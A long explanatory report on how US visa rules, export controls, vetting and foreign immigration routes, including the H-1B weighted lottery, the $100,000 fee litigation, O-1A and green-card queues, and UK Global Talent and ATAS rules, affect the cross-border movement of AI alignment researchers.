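# Export controls, visa rules and the movement of AI alignment researchers across borders

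## Where alignment researchers come from and which permissions they need

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The term here also covers related safety work, including interpretability, which examines a model's internal activity to learn how it produces its outputs, and dangerous-capability testing, which measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Many people in the field work outside the country where they grew up. They can do so only if an immigration authority admits them, export rules allow colleagues to show them the technology, they pass a security check and their own government lets them leave.

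The daily work of alignment researchers resembles other machine-learning research. They might train a small model to behave deceptively and then try to detect the deception, or write the tests that a company runs before it releases a product. Some of this work needs only a laptop and a public model, while some requires access to the internals of an unreleased model, including its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has the file run it. US export controls mostly don't cover research intended for open publication, but they may cover a company's unpublished model internals.

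Some alignment researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, alongside the engineers who build the systems they study. The best-known labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at government safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test advanced models and study their risks. The rest work at nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, or on fellowships, which give newcomers a period of supervised research. MATS, a prominent fellowship, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety.

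### How large the field is and where it works

Known AI safety organisations had an estimated 1,100 full-time posts in September 2025. About 620 were technical, at 68 organisations, and 489 were in policy, governance and advocacy, at 45. A similar estimate for 2022 was about 400. For the 2025 estimate, the compiler searched the web with help from an AI research tool, then used each organisation's website to estimate how many people there worked on safety.

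The errors include both overcounts and undercounts. Apart Research appears twice on the technical list, once with 10 posts and once with 40. A member of the Berkeley centre estimated that it has about 18 technical safety staff, compared with 10 on the list, and noted that many Chinese groups are missing. On the policy side, the list has 25 posts at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there estimated that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerns the governance of very advanced AI.

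A bigger gap is the people who do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation. At ICLR and ICML, two of the three main machine-learning conferences, 999 of the 11,979 papers accepted in 2026 dealt with AI safety. That is 8.3%, against 0.3% at all three conferences in 2019. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the count is approximate. Of the 954 safety papers whose full text could be retrieved, only 150 had a traceable tie to a known safety organisation or funder. The figure of 1,100 is best read as a count of the field's dedicated core, which leaves out an unknown number of academics and company researchers.

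There appears to be no published count of alignment researchers by city. The employers on the 2025 list are concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research have their head offices, and in London, where Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute are based. The institute is the largest employer on the list, with 75 posts. AI research in general is distributed differently. AI World, using papers from NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, names Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs. Some of this difference comes from the list's coverage, since it includes few Chinese safety groups.

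### Where AI researchers come from

No public count of safety researchers by nationality or country of training seems to exist. The nearest thing is a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, but its write-up, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), leaves out most of the geographic data. The figures below therefore cover AI researchers in general. Safety researchers may well differ. If the field recruits mainly through fellowships and nonprofits in California and London, its Chinese share could be much lower.

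*Voices of Innovation*, a July 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the source of an often-quoted estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. CSET drew up three lists of 100 people who had published AI papers from a US institution between 2010 and 2021, one ranked by number of papers, one by citations and one by h-index (the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each). The merged lists contained 217 people. From CVs, LinkedIn profiles and biographies, CSET concluded that at least 152 of them were foreign-born or foreign-educated, including 50 from China and 14 from India.

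The category includes people with only one degree from a foreign university, so a native of Ohio with an Oxford doctorate would count, although the analysts left out anyone whose background they could not establish. Most of the group were over 45, and CSET thinks many of the immigrants among them arrived before 2010, under visa rules that have since changed. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence about who is arriving now.

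Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, gives a similar-looking figure of 72% for the share of elite AI researchers whose first degree is from outside the United States. As worded, the figure includes these researchers wherever they work, so it doesn't show how many of them work in the United States.

Conference authors give a younger and more recent sample. The usual method comes from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and its 2020 predecessor, both from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. Its analysts used NeurIPS authors as a proxy for roughly the top fifth of the profession and recorded where each earned a first degree and where each worked at the time. In 2026 The Economist applied the method to a random sample of 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 conference. In the table below, the 2019 figures and the 2022 workplaces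 come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Sheehan worked on the original tracker. The 18% for American first degrees in 2022 comes from Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership*.

| NeurIPS authors | First degree in China | First degree in US | Working in China | Working in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
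| 2022 | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025 | about 50% | 12% | 37% | 32% |

Every percentage in the table is a share of all the authors sampled. Percentages with other denominators are easily confused with these in secondary accounts. About 35% of 2025 authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, and roughly as many had an American one. Among 2025 authors with a Chinese first degree, 68% worked in China, up from about a third in 2019. MacroPolo also reports that 42% of top researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, which happens to match the share working in the United States. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* gives the newest 37% figure as a share of "the world's top AI researchers", without mentioning that it uses authors at one conference as a proxy for them.

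Two studies report a figure of 87%, but for different groups. CSET found that 87% of the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers on its lists still had a US affiliation in September 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had been at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at US institutions in 2025, with ten at Chinese institutions and three elsewhere. The Economist reports that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree had returned to China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. These results are compatible because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people already settled in America, while the 28% comes from a new sample that includes recent graduates and people who studied in other countries. Together, the results suggest that the change is mostly among younger researchers, who more often stay in China or return early.

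Data on movement into the United States fit that reading, though they also need careful interpretation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors working in the United States in 2025, compared with 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The data exclude China. Net inflow to the United States, on a twelve-month rolling average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The report's summary describes an 89% drop since 2017 in the number of researchers and developers moving to the country, but its mobility section gives only arrivals minus departures, a figure that would also fall if more people left.

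Conference data also leave out part of the profession. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences for promotion, as The Economist points out, while much of America's best talent works in labs that publish little. Those labs employ many alignment researchers, so the omission matters here. Of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, a group that includes marketing and design staff, 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. A count of papers by institution tilts further towards China. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that mainland China and Hong Kong together produced more than half the papers at a leading conference in 2026, and the United States about 32%.

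Country of first degree is a rough guide to origin. Brookings gives the example of Ricky Wang, a member of the core team behind OpenAI's video model Sora, who grew up in China and took a first degree at Berkeley. The tracker's method would count Wang as American and a Tsinghua graduate who became a US citizen long ago as Chinese. None of these datasets records citizenship or immigration status, which most of the legal rules depend on.

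### The four permissions

A researcher who wants to do safety work in another country may need as many as four permissions, each from a different authority.

- Permission to enter and work comes from the host country's immigration authorities, which in the United States are chiefly the State Department's consulates and US Citizenship and Immigration Services. They look at the job, the employer and the applicant's record, and for the H-1B, the main US work visa for graduates in specialist jobs, most employers also face an annual cap and a draw.
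- Permission to see controlled technology comes, in the United States, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Showing such technology to a foreign colleague inside the country counts as an export to that colleague's country, a "deemed export", and the employer may need a licence for it.
- Clearance through vetting comes from the employer's own security staff or, for sensitive government posts, from state vetting officers. They assess the individual, and Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that checks based on risk would let US labs keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad while protecting national security.
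- Permission to leave comes from the home government, and for most people it amounts to a passport. Some governments, China's among them, hold back people whose knowledge they consider valuable.

Each authority decides on different facts, and approval from one does not bind the others. A Chinese citizen with prizes and well-cited papers can get an O-1A, the uncapped US visa for people of extraordinary ability, but the prizes do not help with an export licence, which depends on citizenship and the nature of the technology. A British researcher seldom raises export-control concerns at BIS but can still lose the H-1B lottery. Someone born in China who now has US permanent residence needs no work visa. They also need no export licence, because US export law defines a foreign person, roughly, as anyone who is not a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. A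 government job reserved for citizens remains closed to them. A safety purpose does not settle any of the four decisions, because visa officers and licensing officials treat alignment researchers much like other machine-learning specialists.

Immigration delays can prolong export-control restrictions on a researcher. The usual way out of the foreign-person category is permanent residence, which can take many years. CSET notes that Indian applicants in one common green-card class whose cases came up in November 2022 had waited at least 11 years. During that wait, a researcher with a valid work visa can still need a licence to see particular technology at work.

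Vetting differs from the other three in that a company often makes the decision, and relatively few companies do much of the hiring. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, reconstructed job moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top tenth of recruiting firms received 73% of AI moves in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. The data omit nationality and end before the recent boom, but they suggest that a refusal by one large employer hurts a candidate's prospects more than it once did.

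The permissions a researcher needs can also change with the project. Interpretability work on a public model, if meant for open publication, normally falls under the fundamental research exclusion. That places it outside the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for civilian technology with possible military uses. If the same person moves to an unpublished training method at the same lab, the employer has to check whether it needs an export licence. A researcher who works remotely from their home country does not need a US visa, but sending controlled technology to them there is an ordinary export.

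## US visas and the employers of safety researchers

Foreign researchers at American safety organisations usually hold several immigration statuses in turn. Many start on a student visa, work for a few years on post-degree work authorization, move to an H-1B or O-1A, and get a green card (permanent residence) much later. Most of these steps require a university or an employer to file paperwork, so a researcher's options depend heavily on who is hiring.

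### Student and exchange visas

The F-1 student visa is for people who have been admitted to full-time study at a certified US university and can show that they have the money for it. The government charges about $535 ($350 for registration and $185 for the visa application), and in July 2025 Congress authorised a further $250 charge on most temporary visas. Applications most often fail at the consular interview. Officers must presume that applicants intend to immigrate until they show otherwise, which is difficult for someone whose most likely next job is in San Francisco. Applicants in sensitive technical fields may also wait weeks or months for a security check, which consulates call administrative processing.

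After finishing a degree, international students can do 12 months of work related to their subject under Optional Practical Training (OPT). Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can add 24 months. The application costs roughly $500 and takes up to a few months, and there is no salary threshold or lottery. For the extra 24 months, the employer must use E-Verify, the government's online check of work eligibility, and sign a training plan, which even a five-person nonprofit can do. People lose OPT mainly by applying late or by spending more than 90 days of the first year without work. OPT allows self-employment only in the first year, and this is one of the few legal ways for a recent graduate to do independent research on a grant.

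The J-1 exchange visa requires a sponsor that the State Department has approved. Sponsors include most large universities but few small nonprofits, though some organisations sponsor interns and trainees for other employers for a fee. A research scholar can stay up to five years and a short-term scholar up to six months. Government fees come to about $400. Preparing the paperwork and getting an interview commonly takes two or three months, which is longer than many fellowships allow between the offer and the start date.

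Some J-1 holders must spend two years in their home country after the exchange before they can get an H-1B or a green card. This rule applies if a government paid for the exchange or if the person's skill is on a State Department list for their country. A waiver is possible but slow. The department took China and India off the skills list in December 2024, so the rule now affects fewer AI researchers.

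Foreign students already at US universities can join a three-month fellowship more easily than people applying from abroad. Their university can authorise it as curricular practical training, a form of work permission for placements that are part of a course. People applying from abroad generally can't use a business-visitor visa for a paid placement, because it doesn't permit employment by a US organisation.

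### The H-1B and its weighted draw

The employer files the petition for an H-1B visa, and the job must normally require a degree in a specific subject. The visa lasts three years and can be renewed once, with further extensions for people waiting for a green card. Congress limits new H-1Bs to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a US master's degree or doctorate.

Employers subject to the cap register each candidate in March, for a fee that the law firm Fredrikson puts at $215. If there are too many candidates, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a lottery. From 1 April, employers can file petitions for the candidates selected, who can start work on 1 October at the earliest. Someone who accepted an offer in May 2026 therefore has to wait for the March 2027 lottery and can't start in H-1B status until that October. Recent US graduates can work on OPT while they wait,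 but this option isn't available to a researcher living in London.

Until 2026 every candidate had the same chance of selection. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) replaced the equal draw with one weighted by wage level. The government sets four wage levels for each occupation and area, roughly matching entry-level, qualified, experienced and fully competent workers. A candidate gets one entry at level I, two at level II, three at level III and four at level IV. The department estimated the effect from five-year averages, assuming 320,711 candidates and about 94,900 selections.

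| Wage level | Entries | Chance before | Estimated chance now | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 29.59% | 15.29% | −48% |
| II | 2 | 29.59% | 30.58% | +3% |
| III | 3 | 29.59% | 45.87% | +55% |
| IV | 4 | 29.59% | 61.16% | +107% |

The Department of Homeland Security acknowledges that these figures are approximations. It multiplied the chance for one entry by the number of entries, but a person can win only once, so each extra entry adds a little less than the one before. If one entry has a chance t of succeeding, a person with k entries has a chance of 1−(1−t)^k. With the department's wage mix and number of selections, this formula gives about 17%, 31%, 43% and 52% for levels I to IV. The department's estimate for level IV is therefore nearly nine percentage points too high.

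The first weighted draw, in March 2026, also had far fewer candidates than the department assumed. Registrations fell 38.5%, from 343,981 to 211,600, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers, and only 17.7% of those selected were at the lowest wage level, level I. USCIS had not published selection rates when the law firm Ogletree Deakins reviewed the season after filing closed in June. If USCIS picked 94,900 people from a pool with the old wage mix, the chances of selection were about 28% at level I and 72% at level IV. Level I would then make up 17% of those selected, close to the reported share, so the true odds were probably nearer to these figures than to the official estimate.

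Wage levels are local, so a salary that counts as level III in Pittsburgh may be level I in Berkeley. This disadvantages safety nonprofits, which tend to be in the most expensive cities and pay less than nearby labs. The rule also limits workarounds. If someone will work in several places, the lowest corresponding level counts, and if an offer gives a salary range, the bottom of the range counts.

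Universities and their affiliated nonprofits, nonprofit research organisations and government research organisations are exempt from the cap, so they can skip the draw and file in any month. Since January 2025 a nonprofit has been able to qualify if research is one of its fundamental activities. Previously, research had to be its main activity. Many technical safety groups have a reasonable case under the new wording, but groups that mostly do advocacy or run courses have a weak one. The exemption applies to the job, not the researcher, so someone who leaves a Berkeley laboratory for Anthropic without ever having been counted under the cap must enter the draw.

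### The $100,000 payment

Before September 2025, government fees for an H-1B were $2,000 to $5,000, depending on the employer's size, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Upholds Trump’s $100,000 Fee for H-1B Visas* (2025). On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed the proclamation *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2025). For 12 months from 21 September, it restricted H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States unless they were accompanied by a $100,000 payment. The homeland security secretary could exempt an individual, a company or a whole industry.

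The first official explanation, the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025), said that the payment applied to "any new H-1B visa petitions". USCIS guidance narrowed this on 20 October to people who were abroad without a valid H-1B visa, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The payment generally did not apply to students who changed status from inside the country or to people renewing an H-1B. Universities and other cap-exempt employers had to pay when they hired from abroad.

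Courts then disagreed about whether the president could impose the payment. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities sued in Washington, where Judge Beryl Howell upheld it on 23 December 2025. The dispute centres on a statute that lets the president suspend or restrict the entry of foreigners. The government says that a payment is one such restriction. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, the Chamber argues that only Congress can levy a tax or set H-1B fees, and that a charge this high amounts to a ban on a visa that Congress created. Eakin (2026), in *DC Circ. Skeptical That Review Of $100K H-1B Fee Is Foreclosed*, reported that when the appeal was argued in March 2026, two of the judges seemed uneasy with the government's claim that courts could not review the proclamation at all.

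Twenty states won their challenge to the payment in a Boston court on 8 June 2026. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reports that Judge Leo Sorokin ruled the payment was a tax Congress had not authorised, and found that the government had skipped the required rulemaking. Employers at first got only a few days' relief, because on 12 June he allowed USCIS to keep requiring the money while the appeals court considered whether to suspend his judgment. The First Circuit refused to suspend it on 24 July. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the appeals judges ruled only that the government had not met the test for emergency relief, and did not decide the case itself. In the meantime, the judgment applies nationwide, including to employers in Washington, where Howell had ruled the other way.

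Four days later USCIS agreed to stop collecting the $100,000 H-1B fee. It said that "DHS still plans to collect payment" if a court lifted the order, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *CA1 Denies Government’s Request for Stay on Order Finding $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). Written arguments in the Boston appeal were due to finish on 16 October. The immigration-services company Envoy Global points out that none of the rulings covers refunds for employers that had already paid.

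The administration has since tried two other ways to keep the charge. Trump extended the proclamation for a year on 18 September 2026, three days before it would have lapsed. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) describes the renewal as part of a wider set of limits on hiring skilled foreigners. The renewal does not seem to free the government from the Boston order, but it means the charge could return quickly if the government wins its appeal.

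The second attempt, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), is a proposed rule published on 25 August. It would add $103,265 to the existing fees for every petition under the cap. The department bases the charge on its power to recover the costs of the immigration system. Comments closed on 24 September, and the department can't charge the fee until it issues a final rule. If a final rule is in force by April 2027, the fee would apply to petitions for people selected in the next draw. Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reports that the department expects the fee to raise about $8.8 billion a year. That equals about 85,000 payments, which would require employers to fill every capped place despite the fee.

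The proclamation and the proposed rule would hit different people.

| Hire | $100,000 under the proclamation | $103,265 under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company hires from abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Company hires a graduate already in the US | Generally no | Yes |
| University or exempt nonprofit hires from abroad | Yes | No |
| University or exempt nonprofit hires a graduate already in the US | Generally no | No |

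The proposed rule may matter more for alignment research, because many junior staff at labs and nonprofits come straight from American universities and would lose the protection that the October 2025 guidance gave them. Research nonprofits would have a strong reason to prove that they are exempt from the cap.

### A lab hire and a nonprofit hire

Suppose two people finish American doctorates in machine learning and start work on OPT, which gives each three H-1B draws. One joins a frontier lab at wage level IV. The other joins a small safety nonprofit that pays a level I wage and doesn't qualify for the exemption. If the chance in each yearly draw is p, the chance of at least one success in n draws is 1−(1−p)^n. The table uses the government's estimates of p and NTD's range of ordinary fees, with the lower figure for the nonprofit.

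| | Lab, level IV | Nonprofit, level I |
|---|---|---|
| Selected in one draw | 61.2% | 15.3% |
| Selected within two draws | 84.9% | 28.2% |
| Selected within three draws | 94.1% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary government fees after selection | about $5,000 | about $2,000 |
| The same with the $100,000 payment | about $105,000 | about $102,000 |
| The same with the proposed $103,265 fee | about $108,300 | about $105,300 |

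Under the old equal draw, the lab hire and the nonprofit hire would each have had a 65% chance over three years. The smaller 2026 pool suggests higher odds, which would give the lab hire about a 98% chance and the nonprofit hire about 62%, so the nonprofit would lose much less from the change if registrations stay low. If the nonprofit also raises its researcher's pay to level II after the first failed draw, the official odds imply a 59% chance over three years.

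An employer that loses the H-1B lottery pays only the $215 registration fee and for some legal work, because the $100,000 payment is due with the petition. The employers of these two people would not have owed the $100,000 if the two changed status without leaving the country, but each would have owed it for a colleague hired from Toronto or Bangalore. That is a minor recruiting expense for a lab that spends billions on computing, but at a small nonprofit it could cover most of another junior researcher's salary.

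### The O-1A and other ways round the cap

The O-1A visa has no lottery and no $100,000 payment. To prove extraordinary ability, applicants who have not won a major international prize must meet at least three of eight criteria. Researchers tend to rely on scholarly articles, original contributions of major significance, reviewing other people's work, a critical role at a distinguished organisation, and high pay. Officers then judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that the person is near the top of the field.

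Basic government fees for an O-1 petition run from several hundred dollars to about $1,700, and lawyers often charge $5,000 to $15,000 to assemble the evidence. USCIS will act on the petition within 15 business days for about $3,000 extra, though it may respond by requesting more evidence. The visa lasts up to three years and is renewable. USCIS approves roughly nine in ten O-1 petitions, but that rate is a poor guide to a typical applicant's chances because lawyers discourage weak candidates from filing.

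An experienced lab researcher with cited conference papers and a large salary is a natural candidate. A junior researcher whose best work is a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, will find it harder to gather evidence, because officers are used to journals and conferences. Fellowship alumni can improve their case by reviewing for machine-learning conferences and turning posts into papers.

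O-1A applicants can't file for themselves, but a US agent can file for someone with several clients or funders. An independent researcher with a grant could use this route if contracts or letters describe the planned work. A researcher whose grant has no defined project and who has nobody to act as petitioner will probably fail.

Citizens of some countries have other routes. Australians have their own visa, the E-3, and Canadians and Mexicans can use the TN, a visa for listed professions under the North American trade agreement. Singaporeans and Chileans have a reserved share of H-1Bs. None of these routes has required a lottery in practice. Britons, Indians and Chinese have no equivalent.

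Labs with offices abroad can use the L-1 visa to transfer managers or employees with specialised knowledge to the US after a year at a foreign office, but a nonprofit with one office cannot. Someone who is not selected in the H-1B lottery might spend a year in a lab's London office and return on an L-1.

### Green cards and their queues

Congress allows about 140,000 employment-based green cards each year, including those for spouses and children. People born in any one country can receive only about 7% of them, unless applicants from other countries leave some unused. The queue depends on country of birth, so a Canadian citizen born in Shanghai waits with applicants born in China unless a spouse was born elsewhere.

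There are four main routes for researchers:

- EB-1A, for extraordinary ability, resembles a stricter O-1A. Researchers can file for themselves.
- EB-1B, for outstanding professors and researchers, needs an employer. A private one must have at least three full-time researchers and a record of achievement.
- The EB-2 national interest waiver also lets people file for themselves. They must have an advanced degree or exceptional ability and show that their work has national importance, that they are well placed to advance it, and that the country gains by waiving the usual job offer.
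- The ordinary EB-2 and EB-3 categories usually require the employer to advertise the job and show the Labor Department that no qualified American is available, which takes well over a year.

Government fees for a petition and the final application come to a few thousand dollars. EB-1A petitioners can pay for a decision within 15 business days, but an approved petition only secures a place in the queue. Applicants born in most countries wait a few years at most, while those born in China wait several years and those born in India a decade or more.

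Safety researchers who apply for a national interest waiver have to show that their own project matters nationally, and evidence that AI safety in general is important isn't enough. The waiver seems to suit them because official policy treats AI as a critical technology, but USCIS has approved a much smaller share of these petitions since 2023 than it did before.

People with approved petitions can usually keep their place in the queue when they change employers. If they rely on an ordinary EB-2 or EB-3 petition, the new employer must repeat the labour-market test, which a lab's lawyers do routinely but a nonprofit may never have done.

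The table brings the routes together by employer.

| Employer | Routes that usually fit | Usual point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | OPT followed by H-1B at a high wage level; O-1A; L-1 | The yearly draw for junior staff |
| University or other exempt body | J-1; H-1B in any month | A later move to a company |
| Small nonprofit | OPT; exempt H-1B if research is fundamental to its work; O-1A for senior staff | Legal costs and proof of the exemption |
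| Three-month fellowship | Curricular training for enrolled students; J-1 | Finding a sponsor in time |
| Independent researcher on a grant | First-year OPT; O-1A through an agent; EB-1A or national interest waiver | No employer to file or to prove the work |

### Entry bans and revoked visas

Some researchers meet all the conditions for a visa but can't enter because of their nationality. A proclamation of June 2025 barred or limited entry by nationals of 19 countries, and another raised the total to 39 from 1 January 2026. Iran, where many doctoral students in machine learning come from, is under a full ban. Most of the partial bans, including the one on Nigeria, cover immigrant, visitor, student and exchange visas. A Nigerian researcher can still seek an H-1B or O-1A visa but can't enter on a student visa first, as most people who get those visas do.

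Permanent residents are exempt, as are dual nationals who travel on the passport of a country that is not on the list. In December 2025 USCIS froze many pending applications from nationals of the listed countries, which affected people already in America. In January 2026 the State Department stopped issuing immigrant visas to nationals of 75 countries, including Brazil, Pakistan and Russia.

Chinese graduate students face a separate rule, Proclamation 10043 of May 2020. It denies F-1 and J-1 visas for graduate study or research to Chinese nationals who have studied at, worked for or received funds from an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which uses civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. The government has never published a full list of the institutions, so applicants often learn at the visa interview that the rule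 applies to them. CSET estimated in 2021 that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year, or roughly a fifth of new Chinese graduate students in scientific and technical subjects.

Under the proclamation, a first degree from a university with military ties can count against someone who now works only on interpretability. The proclamation doesn't cover H-1B or O-1A visas, so the same person might be able to join a California company but not a doctoral programme at Berkeley. Consular officers can still order a security check on applicants for those two visas.

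The government can also cancel visas it has already granted. In spring 2025 immigration officials terminated the records of thousands of foreign students, many of whom had had only minor contact with the police, then restored them after a series of court defeats. In May Secretary of State Marco Rubio said his department would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. In August Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome, and no mass revocation by field of study followed. Between Trump's return to office and January 2026, the department revoked about 8,000 student visas across all nationalities, mostly over alleged crimes and overstays.

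In December 2025, US consulates began reviewing the social-media accounts of H-1B applicants. Consulates in India postponed many interviews by months, stranding workers who had gone home to renew a visa. In a cable that month, the State Department also told officers to look for past work in content moderation, fact-checking and online safety, and to refuse applicants who had taken part in censoring Americans. Alignment research is different work, but some safety staff have worked on misuse filters or in the trust-and-safety teams of social networks, and an officer reading a CV may not see the distinction.

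### Researchers refused or delayed

Few immigration cases at organizations that employ safety researchers are public. The best known is that of Kai Chen, a Canadian at OpenAI who had worked on GPT-4.5 and had lived in the United States for 12 years. The US government refused Chen a green card in April 2025. A colleague, Noam Brown, made the refusal public, and Chen planned to work from Vancouver in the meantime. OpenAI initially thought there may have been a problem with the paperwork, which dated from before Chen joined the company. If so, the case shows that a filing error can force an established researcher to leave the country at short notice, but it is weak evidence of official attitudes to AI specialists. Chen also worked mainly on making models more capable, not on safety.

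In April 2025, as part of that year's terminations, officials ended the student status of Xiaotian Liu, a Chinese doctoral student in computer science at Dartmouth who had no criminal record and had not joined any protests. Within days, a federal judge in New Hampshire ordered them to restore it. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union represented Liu, while many of the other affected students had to wait for the general reversal later that month.

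Neither Chen nor Liu is an alignment researcher in the narrow sense, and there appears to be no public count of refusals in the field. Applicants have reason to keep refusals private because publicity can complicate their next application, and employers seldom discuss individual staff. There is also no record of people who never apply because a fellowship can't sponsor them or because they expect to lose the draw.

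## Recruitment by other countries and China's limits on departure

A researcher who loses or avoids the H-1B lottery can look for safety work in other countries, and several governments have recruited scientists from the United States since early 2025. Britain is the obvious alternative because it has the largest cluster of safety employers outside California. For Chinese citizens, it also matters whether their government will let them leave, or leave again after a visit home.

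### Britain's Global Talent visa

The UK's Global Talent visa is for leading or promising people in research, digital technology and the arts. It doesn't tie the holder to an employer, so a researcher can move from a university to a lab, or live on a grant, without applying again. Most applicants first need an endorsement from a body approved by the Home Office, but winners of a few major prizes, such as the Turing Award, don't.

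University staff have the easiest path to endorsement. Queen Mary University of London's *How to apply* explains that the human-resources department gives a supporting statement to people who qualify through an academic appointment or a grant from an approved funder. Other researchers can ask one of the national academies to review their record, and people in technology companies usually apply through Tech Nation, the endorsing body for digital technology. Endorsers want much the same evidence as US officers do for an O-1A, but they also accept promising people who don't yet have a reputation.

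An endorsement decision usually comes within eight weeks, according to *Global Talent Visa UK*, a guide from the commercial adviser Global Citizen Solutions. The applicant then has three months to apply for the visa. The government's guide, *Apply for the Global Talent visa*, says a visa decision usually takes three weeks for people abroad and eight for people already in Britain. Someone applying from San Francisco should therefore allow about 11 weeks for both decisions.

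A Global Talent visa application costs £766, made up of £561 for the endorsement and £205 for the visa. When they apply, applicants must also pay a healthcare surcharge, usually £1,035 for each year of the visa. A researcher applying alone for the full five years pays £5,941 upfront. With a partner and one child, who pays a lower surcharge of £776 a year, the total is £16,528. Applicants who are refused endorsement lose the £561, according to the University of Oxford's *Global Talent visa costs*. Oxford lends its staff money for these costs, but a newcomer on a small independent grant may have to cover them alone.

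Researchers can apply to settle permanently after three years, and Goldsmiths' *Global Talent visa* notes that time spent abroad on research counts towards the three years. Some people in digital technology need five years. In November 2025 the government proposed raising the usual wait for settlement from five years to ten, but it planned to keep the three-year wait for Global Talent holders.

Two other British visas suit people whose record isn't strong enough for an endorsement. An employer with a sponsor licence can hire them through the Skilled Worker visa, normally at a salary of at least £41,700. The High Potential Individual visa lets recent graduates of highly ranked foreign universities come without a job offer and work for two years, or three with a doctorate. A new Berkeley graduate could use it to join a small safety nonprofit in London, but the visa doesn't lead directly to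 settlement.

Britain also set up a £54 million Global Talent Fund in 2025, which pays relocation and research costs for scientists who move to one of a dozen British universities and institutes. The fund covers many fields and gives the money to the host institutions, so a safety researcher benefits only if one of them chooses to recruit in AI.

### Security screening at British universities

Some foreign researchers in Britain also need a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which the Foreign Office runs. According to the University of Bath, the scheme covers subjects in which knowledge could help develop advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. At doctoral level and above, these include computer science and AI.

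Whether a researcher needs a certificate depends first on nationality. The University of York's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* lists the exemptions: citizens of the European Union, the rest of the European Economic Area, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland, South Korea and the United States. Chinese, Indian and Iranian citizens are not exempt. Heriot-Watt University's *ATAS Rules applicable to Academic and Research Staff* adds that people with a second nationality from an exempt country don't need a certificate.

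The certificate is free, but the University of York warns researchers to expect a wait of at least two weeks, and it can't issue the sponsorship document for a Skilled Worker visa until the certificate arrives. The University of Manchester says in *Working with staff members (postdoctoral researchers or visiting researchers)* that anyone who changes research focus must apply again. That could delay a safety researcher who moves, for example, from interpretability to testing whether models can help design pathogens.

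According to FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* (2025), the scheme applies only to employers that also hold a licence to sponsor students, which are mostly universities. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher at Oxford may therefore need a certificate to study a public model, while a Chinese engineer at Google DeepMind with access to unreleased model weights presumably does not. ATAS does little to protect the secrets of frontier labs, which have to vet their own staff.

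It is less clear how the scheme treats people on a Global Talent visa. The government's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*, lists the visas for which applicants need the certificate beforehand, including the Student and Skilled Worker visas but not Global Talent. But Heriot-Watt also asks for a certificate from people on several unlisted visas, such as the High Potential Individual visa, before they begin research in a covered subject. A Global Talent holder would be wise to check with the university before starting work.

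### Canada, the European Union and Singapore

Foreign researchers have two main routes into Canada. Under the Global Talent Stream, an employer can hire someone in a listed technical job, and the government aims to decide on the job offer and then the work permit in about two weeks each. Under Express Entry, the government ranks people by age, education, language skills and work experience, and invites those with the highest scores to apply for permanent residence. Applicants don't need an employer, and the government aims to decide within six months of a complete application. Canada's main centre for safety work is Montreal, which has the Mila institute and LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started in 2025.

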